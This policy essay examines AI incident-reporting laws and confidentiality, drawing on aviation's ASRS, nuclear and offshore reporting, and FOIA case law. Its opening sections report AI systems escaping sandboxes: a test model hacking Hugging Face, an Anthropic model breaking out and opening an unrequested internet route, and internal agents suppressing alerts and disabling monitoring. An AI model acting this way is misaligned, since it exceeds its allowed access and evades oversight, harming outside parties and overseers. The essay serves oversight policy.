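The EU code probably covered the attack, since it treats cyberattacks by a model as serious cybersecurity breaches, which developers must report within five days. OpenAI could have argued that the attack came from an internal test and that one of the two models was unreleased, but CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* indicates that the other was already public. A spokesperson said OpenAI had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities, which leaves open whether the AI Office was among them.

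Both American bills would probably have required a report of the attack. Under the FRONTIER Act it would count as a loss of control, although the bill does not define that term. Under the AI Incident Reporting Act it would count as an attempt to gain unauthorised access. That bill exempts behaviour that arises solely because an evaluation was designed to elicit it, but OpenAI's test called for hacking inside the sandbox, not for leaving it.

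Other cases would be harder. KQED also describes an episode from April, when a researcher dared an early Mythos model from Anthropic to escape its closed environment and get a message out. The model did so, then built a route to the wider internet, which the researcher apparently had not asked for.

Each of these deadlines depends on what the developer knows. Hugging Face stopped the attack days before OpenAI connected it to its own test, so even under a 72-hour rule, OpenAI might not have reported it until after Hugging Face had noticed. The clock might have started earlier if the activity in May gave OpenAI reason to believe that it had lost control of a model. But no rule in the table starts the clock when a competent developer *should* have noticed, so a company with poor monitoring gets more time to report.

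American laws that aren't specific to AI fill only some of the gaps. CNA points out that listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of finding it material to investors, and that every state requires notice when a breach exposes certain personal data. Neither duty necessarily requires a company to report that a model misbehaved in a test.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack in November under the state's nuisance and unfair-competition laws, calling it one of 80 known incidents. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the complaint also cites OpenAI's own later reports, including its discovery that agents deployed inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. This shows other developers that a voluntary disclosure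 may be cited in a lawsuit.

### Summaries of risk from internal use

The second kind of report should reveal findings like the one about disabled monitoring. SB 53 requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary every three months of "any assessment" they have made of the catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act contain similar duties. These summaries matter because a company can use a model heavily for months internally without the model causing a reportable incident.

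The California duty gives the developer a lot of discretion. The developer can choose another "reasonable schedule" by telling the office in writing, whereas New York and the FRONTIER Act require the recipient to agree. California's law does not specify what the summary must contain. It requires a summary of any assessment, so a developer that assesses less has less to summarise. Developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they assess internal risks, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and they can be fined for not following it. This limits how little assessment they can do, although they write the framework themselves.

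SB 53 bars materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The ban makes no exception for confidential statements, so it should cover a slanted confidential summary. The equivalent clause in the FRONTIER Act applies only to the reports that developers publish when they release a model. General federal law already makes it a crime to lie to a federal agency, but proving a deliberate lie is harder than showing that a summary was misleading.

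### What California has received

California's Office of Emergency Services has set up a confidential portal for both kinds of report, according to its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. It is unclear how many reports the portal has received. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She also said that when the law passed, none of the frontier companies met its thresholds for an incident report.

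The office's annual reports, due from January 2027, must include anonymised totals for incidents. If the first report shows none, readers will not be able to tell whether companies had no incidents or did not report them. The law does not require a total for internal-risk summaries, which would be more informative because large developers should be filing them regularly whether or not anything has gone wrong. If five companies were each due to file four a year, a total of 12 would show that some had missed a deadline or agreed a slower schedule, without revealing any secrets.

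*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, argues that early choices, such as how officials sort information about incidents, will shape California's approach for years. It also calls on the state to ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. The Hugging Face case suggests that the state currently does not receive enough.

California is considering changes to its AI law. In August OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to recommend how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). Their November recommendations would cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days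 to 48 hours and make developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). The recommendations are not binding, but from 7 December legislators can introduce bills to enact them (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*).

The computing figure would give officials a direct measure of AI R&D automation. The same package would also let the state cap the use of AI to design its successors, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). A developer that reported a high figure could give the state grounds to restrict its research, so developers would have a strong reason to define "automate" narrowly.

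Congress could also make California's changes irrelevant. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER Act from Rep. Trahan's office says the bill would stop states from imposing new incident-reporting duties on AI developers, and names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. State attorneys general could still choose to receive the federal reports and sue developers that fail to file them.

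### An exchange run by industry

In August 2026 the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source software projects, proposed a voluntary alternative called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). A working group of the Open Secure AI Alliance wrote the draft, mainly for security incidents. It went out for public comment, with a pilot to follow. Participating organisations would share findings with each other and might later publish some of them with advice on defence. Governments and standards bodies could take part only as "non-controlling observers".

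SAFE could spread technical lessons faster than a state office that receives a short statement 15 days after the event. But governments would be observers with no power to demand reports, and the draft offers companies no immunity in return for them. Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN official, supports the idea in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* but worries that the founding members will decide what counts as an incident during the pilot, before anyone else has much say. He wants reports to stay confidential and their lessons to be public by default. Under his proposal, the company involved could correct errors but could not decide alone what is safe to publish.

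A reader replied that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft stray without waiting for the pilot's report, whereas the public learned of the recent AI escapes only when companies chose to reveal them. The comparison is imperfect because Hugging Face did see the attack on its own systems, but no outside victim can report an escape that stays within the developer's network. Accascina accepted the reader's point but said SAFE would at least provide a common record where none exists.

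## How aviation separates the recipient of reports from the regulator

Accascina modeled SAFE on the US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers have used it to report hazards and their own mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which enforces the rules, sees the reports only after NASA has removed the names, except for reports of accidents or crimes.

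### A warning that stayed inside one airline

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was flying from Indianapolis to Washington in a storm when crosswinds forced it to divert from National Airport to Dulles. A controller cleared the crew for the approach, and they took this as permission to descend immediately to 1,800 feet, an altitude that was safe only later in the approach. The Boeing 727 hit a ridge about 25 nautical miles west of Dulles, killing all 92 people on board.

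Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place, at night, and narrowly missed the mountain. They realised this only after landing, and reported it to a new internal programme at United, which warned all the airline's pilots. NASA's *ASRS*, a paper on the case for confidential reporting, explains that no system existed for passing such a warning to other airlines.

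Linda Connell, who directed ASRS until 2018, gave a more troubling account in the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association's *Safety through confidentiality*. She said that United had told the FAA that its crews found the wording of approach clearances confusing, and that the FAA "didn't know what to do with the information". If so, the government had a warning before the crash but no way to use it.

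### Why pilots would not report to the FAA

The FAA set up a reporting programme in the spring of 1975. It promised not to use a report against the person who sent it, and it offered to waive penalties for people involved in the incident unless they had committed a crime, had an accident or behaved recklessly. The programme failed to attract many reports. According to Connell, it received none in its first six months. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) cites testimony that reporting rose about tenfold when NASA took over, which implies that the FAA had received at least a few.

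Pilots and controllers had reasons to distrust the offer. Between 1968 and 1971, the FAA had collected reports of near misses between aircraft and granted immunity to those who reported them. It withdrew the immunity after about a year, the number of reports fell sharply, and the FAA abandoned the scheme. Aviation groups also believed that the FAA had manipulated or omitted data in a supposedly cooperative study of near mid-air collisions.

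The Air Line Pilots Association told the FAA that the regulator could not be the recipient of the reports, and proposed NASA instead. Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center were already studying human error in aviation, so NASA had its own use for the reports. The FAA agreed to pay for the system. The main pilots' and controllers' organisations supported it after some small changes, including the removal of airline names and aircraft makes from the database. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976 and received 1,464 reports in its first quarter, according to Billings, Lauber and colleagues (1976).

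The FAA had offered to waive penalties both before and after NASA began receiving the reports, so the change of recipient is the most obvious explanation for the rise. However, the organisations had also begun urging their members to report, which may explain part of it. In the earlier near-miss scheme, the reports stopped when the immunity ended, even though the recipient stayed the same. Pilots seem to have needed both immunity and a recipient separate from the regulator, and they gave little weight to a promise of immunity from an agency they distrusted.

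### What happens to a report

In CircleID, Accascina describes one of his own reports. While piloting a plane in California, he flew through a corner of the controlled airspace around a busy airport. Another radio call had drowned out the part of the controller's message that distinguished "you are cleared" from "remain clear", so he mistakenly thought he had permission to enter.

A pilot who reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) fills in a form, nearly always online. The pilot enters a name, address and telephone numbers in a strip at the top, then gives details of the aircraft, weather and airspace and describes what happened. NASA stamps the report with the date, and two analysts read it within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The senior analysts are experienced pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics.

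The analysts first look for crimes and accidents, which the system does not cover. NASA sends those reports, with the name attached, to the Justice Department or to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents. The analysts also look for hazards that need fixing quickly, and NASA sends alerts about these, without names, to the FAA, an airport or whoever else can deal with them.

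When several people report the same event, the analysts combine their accounts into one record. They then choose which reports to study in detail, and may call the reporter with questions. In 1979 they wanted to call back about 16% of reporters, and they reached about 70% of those. NASA can do this because it knows who the reporter is for a short time, whereas the staff of an anonymous hotline could not call a pilot back.

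After the analysis, NASA returns the strip to the reporter as proof of filing and keeps no copy. Analysts remove names, companies and other identifying details from the text, and often replace the airport's name with "ZZZ". NASA then destroys the original and puts the finished record in a public database. Only about 7% of reports reach the database, according to AOPA. AOPA also reported in 2018 that ASRS had never revealed a reporter's identity in more than a million reports.

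The analysts are not allowed to check a report by contacting anyone other than the person who filed it. ASRS is therefore good at finding out why a pilot misunderstood a clearance, but it has little ability to confirm the controller's exact words.

### What the FAA gives up

A federal regulation forbids the FAA to use the reports, or information derived from them, in any enforcement action, except in cases of accidents and crimes. But the FAA might learn of the same event from radar or from a witness. It therefore also offers a waiver. Even if it finds that a pilot broke a rule, it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

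- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that he or she sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot became aware of it or should have.

A pilot who misheard a clearance would normally qualify, and one who knowingly cut through the airspace to save time would not. Because the last condition includes the words "should have", a pilot who fails to notice an obvious mistake can lose the waiver, whereas the AI incident laws give a developer with poor monitoring more time.

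The FAA's original terms were much more generous. If anyone reported an incident within five days, the FAA waived penalties for everybody involved and stopped investigating. In March 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, proposed abolishing the waiver. Bond told Congress that the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977 but had lost another 116 because of the waiver, about a quarter of the total. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation.

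Pilots and controllers objected, as did John Burton, the congressman whose subcommittee oversaw the FAA. Burton found that 28% of the halted cases had failed only because the FAA had not asked NASA about a report within the 45-day limit. Eisenbraun recounts that many in the industry also misunderstood the plan, thinking it would let the FAA build cases from the reports themselves. Bond had never proposed that, but the FAA could not easily correct the misunderstanding because it was distrusted.

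The two sides compromised, and the new terms took effect on 1 July 1979. Since then the waiver has covered only the person who files, and the FAA has been free to finish its investigation and record a violation. Reynard wrote *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* while directing ASRS in the 1990s, and judged there that the broader waiver would eventually have destroyed the system, because the FAA also had to enforce its rules. Reynard thought a reporting system might succeed without a waiver, but not without the ban on using its reports for enforcement.

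### How many people report

The system's designers expected about 2,000 reports a year. They got more than twice that from the start, and the number kept growing after the FAA narrowed the waiver.

| Period | Reports received |
|---|---|
| Late 1970s | More than 5,000 a year |
| About 1997 | About 32,000 a year |
| 2014 | 90,100 |
| 2019 | 107,879 |
| 2020 | 65,656 |
| 2023 | 106,087 |

The 1990s figure comes from *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997), and the later figures come from NASA's briefing. By April 2026 the total had passed 2.3 million, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

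This growth shows that the system did not need the broad waiver, but pilots' willingness to report to NASA has grown less than the number of reports. Many airlines now run their own reporting programmes and pass the reports on to NASA, and filing online takes less effort than posting a form. People also report for reasons other than protecting themselves. Connell said that about 42% of reports did not involve breaking a rule.

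### What the reports achieved

Some of the alerts clearly removed a danger. In the late 1970s, two pilots reported that controllers near Las Vegas had assigned them an altitude of 3,500 feet over terrain they might not clear. One of them had asked at least three times for the minimum safe altitude before learning that it was 4,800 feet. NASA told the FAA, which changed its procedures before anyone died. A similar hazard had killed the passengers on Flight 514. Decades later, pilots complained of blinding glare from the mirrors of a solar power plant in the California desert. The operators eventually repositioned the mirrors after an ASRS alert.

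NASA had issued only 7,436 such alerts by the end of 2023, about one for every 278 reports. The other reports are useful mainly in bulk, for research and training. NASA says ASRS considerably influenced the "sterile cockpit" rule of 1981, which bans non-essential conversation and tasks during critical phases of flight.

Bond told Congress that the FAA's regional directors unanimously thought ASRS had produced no significant data they did not already have, and that some of it was nearly a year old. He was arguing for a change that might have ended the system, so his assessment was not neutral. But even the system's advisory committee, which was enthusiastic about it, concluded in 1979 that it had not yet caused significant changes in the organisations that run American aviation.

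It is hard to say how many accidents the reports have prevented. As Reynard put it, "It is impossible to document a non-event." Reynard still thought it reasonable to assert that ASRS had saved lives, and the Las Vegas case makes that plausible.

Comparing the number of reports with the number of accidents does not settle the matter either, because people choose whether to report. A rise could mean that flying has become more dangerous, or that more pilots trust the system. Reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, but the pandemic had grounded much of the world's fleet, so the fall is weak evidence about candour. Controllers sent in 44.5% of the reports in the late 1970s and 3% (266 of 8,846) in February 2026. This drop does not show that they became more careful, because they now have a reporting programme of their own. NASA warns that voluntary reports are not a representative sample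 of the events they describe, although people sometimes treat them as one.

The same caution applies to AI, where officials would learn more from reading incident reports than from counting them. If California's second annual total of AI incidents is much larger than its first, the increase might reflect worse models, a wider legal definition or more honest developers.

### The 2025 collision in Washington

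On 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. The helicopter's route crossed the approach to one of the runways. It left at most 75 feet between a helicopter and a landing plane, according to the Associated Press' *Investigators say deadly midair collision near DC followed years of ignored warnings* (2026).

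The FAA had received many warnings. It did not move the route after a very similar near miss in 2013, and in 2023 it refused a regional supervisor's request to reduce traffic at the airport. The NTSB counted 15,200 incidents since 2021 in which helicopters and commercial planes came too close near the airport, including 85 close calls, according to a Reuters story in Malay Mail, *US safety board* (2026). The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* found that the FAA had neither analysed such data sufficiently nor acted on recommendations from its own controllers and from helicopter operators. The NTSB included these failures in its official finding on the probable cause, along with the placement of the route.

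Part of the problem was disagreement over what the data showed. Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, told the board that a programme pooling data from across the industry had produced estimates of close encounters that conflicted with later estimates. Jennifer Homendy, the NTSB chair, told the Senate that the FAA still needed a simple definition of a close call (FedScoop, *FAA, DOD data silos were partly to blame*).

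Some staff also told investigators that managers had discouraged them from reporting problems because it made their facility "look bad", according to The Spokesman-Review's *FAA ignored warnings before DCA crash, federal investigators say*. Others were afraid to speak on the record. Half a century after NASA opened ASRS, some staff still feared reporting to their own organisation.

The collision shows that candid warnings can accumulate for years without effect, even at an agency with full power to act on them. The FAA had approved the helicopter route, so it was also judging complaints about its own decision. The collision is not evidence that ASRS fails to produce candid reports, because the warnings that the investigators stressed came largely from traffic data and from people who spoke to the FAA directly.

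The investigation did not settle the matter. By September 2026, the board considered 11 of the FAA's 33 responses to the NTSB's recommendations unacceptable (Ryan 2026, *NTSB*). Two months later, a National Academies report called for stronger safety oversight and a full assessment of how much traffic the airport can handle (Ryan 2026, *National Academies Warns of Continued Safety Risks at DCA*).

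### Who could receive AI reports

No body that now receives reports from AI developers is as well separated from enforcement as NASA. The EU AI Office is the least separated, because it enforces the rules against the companies that report to it. The FAA was in roughly the same position when its own reporting programme failed in 1975, except that it had offered to waive penalties.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) looks more like NASA. It tests unreleased models under voluntary agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, and it is part of NIST, the federal standards institute, whose work is mostly technical. But NIST is part of the Commerce Department, which also administers the export controls that took two Anthropic models off the market in June 2026. A developer that reports to CAISI in confidence has to trust that the information will not reach another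 office under the same secretary. NASA and the FAA, by contrast, have separate heads and a written agreement that NASA will not pass on the names of people who file reports.

CAISI's position is also insecure. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported in May 2026 that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments but still had no permanent legal standing. Its previous director, Collin Burns, had lost the job after four days amid White House concern about Burns's ties to Anthropic. Pilots could rely on ASRS partly because, as Connell recalled, legislation named NASA as the recipient of reports instead of leaving the choice open.

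Britain set up its AI Security Institute in 2023 as a research body, not a regulator, inside the government's science ministry. Developers have less to fear from this arrangement than from the EU's, though the institute is close to ministers who might later write rules for them. SAFE, the industry's proposed exchange, is the furthest from any regulator, but it has no public body in NASA's role, and the companies that take part would also run it.

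| Recipient | Can it punish those who report? | How far is it from a body that can? |
|---|---|---|
| NASA, for aviation | No | Separate agency, with a written bar on passing on names |
| EU AI Office | Yes | No separation |
| CAISI | No | Same department as the export-control office |
| UK AI Security Institute | No | Inside a government ministry |
| SAFE | No | Outside government |

NASA's paper identifies a weakness in systems closed to outsiders. An organisation may be tempted to suppress information that makes it look bad or helps its competitors, which prevents the rest of the industry from learning from it. United's 1974 programme worked well for the airline itself. An exchange among AI companies would reach more people than one company's programme, but developers outside it could still repeat mistakes its members already understand.

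### The risk that nobody listens

One disadvantage of an independent recipient is that it cannot make anyone act. According to NASA's own briefing, ASRS "has no direct authority to directly correct safety issues" and depends on the cooperation of others. In its first quarter, ASRS issued 130 alerts and received 108 replies, and someone was acting on 70 of the alerts (54%). Some of the others may not have needed action.

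An independent recipient may get more candid reports than a regulator would, but it relies on officials to act on them. Whether separation leads to more action depends on how candid developers would be with the regulator. Suppose, purely for illustration, that developers would send a regulator a candid report 20% of the time and the regulator would act on 80% of those, so that action followed in 16% of cases. If developers were candid with an independent recipient 70% of the time, separation would lead to more action as long as officials acted on more than 23% of the candid reports it passed on. If developers would instead be candid with the regulator 60% of the time, because logs and victims make concealment risky, officials would need to act on more than 69%.

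The first case is more like a forecast, which a developer can slant with little risk of being caught, and the second is more like a serious incident. The argument for an independent recipient is therefore stronger for forecasts. A government could reasonably send the two kinds of report to different bodies, but the one receiving forecasts would also need to know about incidents to judge whether the forecasts made sense.

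Withholding the reporter's identity would also hinder officials more in AI than it usually does in aviation. The FAA can correct a confusing chart without knowing which pilot misread it. But if a developer reports that its unreleased model can disable monitoring, the hazard is inside that company, and officials can do little until they know which company it is. ASRS forwards its most serious cases, accidents and crimes, with the names attached. An AI recipient could do the same above some level of danger, but developers would then have the strongest reason to withhold the reports that governments most need.

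The reporters also differ. ASRS protects individuals, who may report a mistake that their employer would prefer to hide, while the AI laws mostly ask companies to report on themselves. An engineer at an AI developer who could report a near miss directly to an outside body would be more like a pilot who uses ASRS. Hooey (2021), in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System*, stresses that ASRS is not a whistleblowing system and is used to learn why something happened instead of who was to blame. A channel for engineers would probably have to work the same way for them to trust it and their employers to tolerate it.

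If the recipient had its own power to punish, it would be harder to ignore, but reporters would distrust it again. It would be better to require the agencies that already have power to respond to its alerts. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) suggests that existing regulators could deal with many of the risks that a reporting system uncovers, perhaps without new AI-specific powers. A law could require those regulators to answer each alert in writing by a fixed date, and let the recipient publish the number of unanswered alerts. The NTSB similarly publishes its verdicts on the FAA's responses, which has not made the FAA comply but does let Congress and the public see where it has not.

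The recipient also needs a secure budget. A regulator that funds an independent recipient can weaken it by limiting its budget, even if the regulator never asks who filed a report. The FAA funds ASRS, and according to Connell, that funding stayed flat from 1997 to 2018 while the number of reports roughly tripled.

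## Keeping reports from the public and from rivals

A developer that trusts the recipient not to punish it may still worry about who else will read its report. In the United States, anyone can request a federal agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), and the agency must release them unless one of the act's nine exemptions applies. Requesters include journalists, campaigners, and companies that want to learn about their competitors.

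### The two exemptions that matter most

Exemption 3 applies when another statute protects the information. This protects a company more dependably because the agency does not have to show that release would harm anyone. Statutes enacted since 2009 must cite Exemption 3 to qualify. Judges can still disagree about particular statutes, and the Department of Justice keeps a list that marks those on which courts have split.

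Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and "privileged or confidential" commercial or financial information that a company gives the government. It would be the main protection for a developer's forecast unless Congress passed a statute to protect such forecasts. How much it protects depends on the meaning of "confidential", which courts have changed twice since 1974.

In that year, a federal appeals court in Washington decided that information was confidential if its release would probably make it harder for the government to obtain such information in future, or would substantially harm the company's competitive position. An agency that wanted to withhold a report therefore needed evidence of harm.

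### The nuclear industry's safety reports

After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to improve safety at their plants. INPO compiled reports from plant employees' candid comments and voluntarily shared them with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). According to Cowen's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, it did so on condition that the NRC would not release the reports without INPO's consent. The Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, requested the reports under FOIA and sued when the NRC refused.

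The courts struggled to apply the 1974 test. CaseBriefsCo's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nrc* recounts that an appeals panel found too little evidence that the NRC would lose access to the reports. When the case came back, the appeals court asked for findings on whether disclosure would reduce the reports' quality. That question matters more for candour, because INPO could have kept sending reports after its employees had stopped speaking frankly.

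In 1992 the full appeals court stopped requiring such evidence. It ruled that Exemption 4 protects any commercial or financial information a company provides voluntarily and would not customarily release to the public. Four of the eleven judges dissented, objecting that the rule went against FOIA's main purpose, disclosure, and ignored what the information was about, according to ELR's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC*.

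The court kept the 1974 test for information that companies had to provide. The Department of Justice's *The Critical Mass Distinction Under Exemption 4* (1993) explains that a company may stop volunteering information if an agency publishes it, whereas the agency will keep receiving information that the law requires the company to report. The agency's main concern with required information is therefore whether it stays reliable.

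That concern is serious for forecasts, because a legal duty can't easily make a company file an honest forecast. Under the 1992 ruling, a developer's voluntary forecast would have been safe from disclosure as long as the developer normally kept such forecasts secret. To withhold the same forecast filed under a legal duty, the agency would have needed evidence of harm. Yet a developer under a duty has just as much reason to slant its forecast if it expects the public to read it.

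It was also hard to predict whether a report would count as voluntary or required. According to the Department of Justice, a report was still voluntary if the agency could have demanded it but had not. But a report counted as required if it was even an informal condition of doing business with the government. A developer that shared test results to win a federal contract could therefore have lost the stronger protection, even though no law ordered it to report.

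### The Supreme Court's simpler test

The present test comes from a case that began when the *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, asked the Department of Agriculture how much individual shops received through the federal food-stamp programme. After a two-day trial, a judge found that any competitive harm to the shops was "speculative at best". The department decided not to appeal, according to slides from the Department of Justice, so a trade association, the Food Marketing Institute, intervened and appealed. An AI developer might have to do the same if the agency holding its report stopped defending the report's confidentiality.

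In 2019 the Supreme Court sided with the association and rejected the requirement of substantial competitive harm. The Department of Justice's *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* summarises the ruling as holding that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. Justice Breyer, joined by two colleagues, would still have required genuine harm to the owner's economic or business interests, not just embarrassment. Many incident reports would embarrass a developer without revealing anything a rival could use. Under the majority's test, the developer can keep such a report secret if the information counts as commercial.

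The court did not decide whether the assurance of privacy is essential. The Justice Department later advised agencies that such an assurance is not currently required, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Issues FOIA Exemption 4 Guidance Following Argus Leader* (2019). The open question is one reason a voluntary forecast may still be safer from disclosure than a compelled one. A volunteer can refuse to send anything until the agency promises secrecy, as INPO did, but a company under a legal duty must file regardless. That company may struggle to claim confidentiality if the agency announced beforehand that it would publish the filings.

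A developer can also weaken its claim to confidentiality by disclosing information publicly. OpenAI cannot call its March 2028 goal for an automated researcher confidential, because its chief executive announced it. It could still protect its private estimate of the probability of meeting that goal on time.

When Exemption 4 applies, the agency usually must withhold the information. Mondaq's *Department of Justice Issues New Guidance on Exemption 4* notes that the exemption covers the same information as the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose such material without legal authority.

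### Clauses written for AI reports

The AI Incident Reporting Act, Representative Moran's bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would remove most of this uncertainty for the reports it covers. It cites Exemption 3, so a court would not have to decide whether a report was commercial, voluntary or customarily private. It would also override state and local laws that require disclosure.

Under another clause, a company does not waive legal privilege by submitting information. Lawyers often help investigate an incident, and a company can normally keep its communications with them out of court. If it gives those communications to a regulator, it may lose that right against everyone else, including people suing it. Without the clause, a cautious lawyer would advise the company to report the bare facts and leave out its analysis of what went wrong, which is often the most useful part.

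California's SB 53 exempts incident reports, summaries of internal risk and reports from employees from the state's public-records law. The exemption lets officials refuse a request for these documents, but it does not by itself forbid officials from publishing them. SB 53 also requires the Office of Emergency Services to restrict the summaries of internal risk to staff who need to know.

In Europe, Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain, including trade secrets and source code. They may request only strictly necessary data, and must protect it with adequate cybersecurity and delete it when they no longer need it. People can still request documents under the EU's general access law. The Commission can refuse in order to protect commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest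 in disclosure. A developer that reports a public danger can't be certain how an EU court would weigh these interests.

### The statistical model

Federal statistics agencies can promise stronger confidentiality. Under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA), an agency that collects data under a pledge of confidentiality may use them only for statistics unless the company consents to another use. Without that consent, the agency may not use data that identify the company for regulation or law enforcement, or release them under FOIA. An official who wilfully discloses such data faces up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000, compared with a maximum of one year in prison under the Trade Secrets Act.

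The offshore oil industry has used this model since 2015. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster killed 11 workers in 2010, the industry's safety regulator wanted to learn about near misses, but companies had little reason to report them to their inspector. The regulator therefore arranged for the Bureau of Transportation Statistics, which is in a different department, to run the SafeOCS reporting system. The bureau publishes combined findings, and the regulator cannot see which company sent which report.

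Despite this secrecy, few companies took part in the voluntary near-miss programme at first. The bureau later made participation easier by accepting safety records that companies already kept, and the participants came to account for a large share of offshore production. Since 2016, the government has also required operators to report failures of the equipment that prevents blowouts, and those reports go to the bureau under the same protection. Pilots took up NASA's system much faster, but reporting could earn them a waiver of penalties, a direct benefit that offshore companies did not get.

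CIPSEA would suit AI forecasts better than serious incidents. The Commerce Department contains two statistics agencies, the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. Either could in principle ask developers when they expect to automate most of their research and share only the combined answer with other officials. But if a developer reported under CIPSEA's confidentiality pledge that a model had escaped, the statisticians would need the developer's consent before telling security officials which company needed help, and that would prevent a quick response.

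### How a protected report can still get out

Outside the statistical model, confidentiality rules leave a report open to many readers in government.

| Rule | Who else may see a report that names the developer |
|---|---|
| FOIA Exemption 4 | Others in government, since FOIA limits only release to the public |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Other federal agencies, including intelligence and law enforcement; ten congressional leaders must be told of each report |
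| California SB 53 | For incident reports: the legislature, the governor, state agencies and the federal government |
| EU AI Act, Article 78 | National authorities, and foreign regulators that have agreed to keep it confidential |
| CIPSEA | People doing statistical work under the same duty of secrecy |

Moran's bill would require the Secretary of Commerce to tell the ten leaders about a report within 48 hours if it concerns an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, and within 30 days otherwise. Its restrictions apply to any "agency" that receives the information, but the definition of "agency" excludes Congress. The Constitution also protects members from prosecution for what they say in debate, so a leader who read out a company's report on the floor of the House would probably face no legal penalty. The Secretary could reduce the risk of disclosure by sending only a short notice, because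 the bill doesn't require giving the leaders the full report. Congress still has a good reason to want the notice, because without it a department might be able to ignore a warning without anyone outside the executive branch knowing.

Confidential information can leak even when no law requires its disclosure. In August 2026, White House officials told a few technology companies that they would not publish a new framework for testing AI models. People familiar with the meeting described it to Semafor, and other journalists soon reported parts of the framework. Officials who have read a company's confidential reports may also later take jobs at a rival, and rules about records do little to control how they use what they remember.

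Hackers could also steal the reports. In 2016, hackers broke into the filing system of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and stole companies' earnings announcements before publication. Traders used them to make more than $4 million. A collection of AI developers' forecasts could be worth much more to investors, and foreign intelligence services would want it too. The recipient can limit the damage by asking for less, such as dates and probabilities without the research plans behind them, but officials would then find it harder to judge whether the forecasts were honest.

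### The secret testing framework

The framework that leaked in August became the main subject of dispute over secrecy in American AI policy. It lets developers submit a model for government review up to 30 days before release. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reported that it covers closed-source models that are state of the art and pose national-security risks, but that a person familiar with the briefing said it defined neither term clearly. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or even say that one took place.

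In June, administration officials had already told CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to stop publishing its assessments of models, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the framework under FOIA and sued on 1 September. The group argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) that the executive branch is choosing which companies may release products, and which customers get early access, without oversight from Congress or the public. The government handed over 132 pages in September, but they revealed very little, according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026).

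On 30 October the government withheld the remaining 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the official index. The government cited national security, Exemption 3 and the privacy of internal deliberations for withholding the seven-page framework. Another 28 records name the "trusted partners" cleared to use a model before its release. The government also cited Exemption 4 for those, saying the names came from developers' confidential customer lists.

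The government relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 for Exemption 3. The act has an expiry date, and it lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025 before Congress temporarily extended it. Developers would be unwise to rely on a temporary statute for reports they want to keep secret for years.

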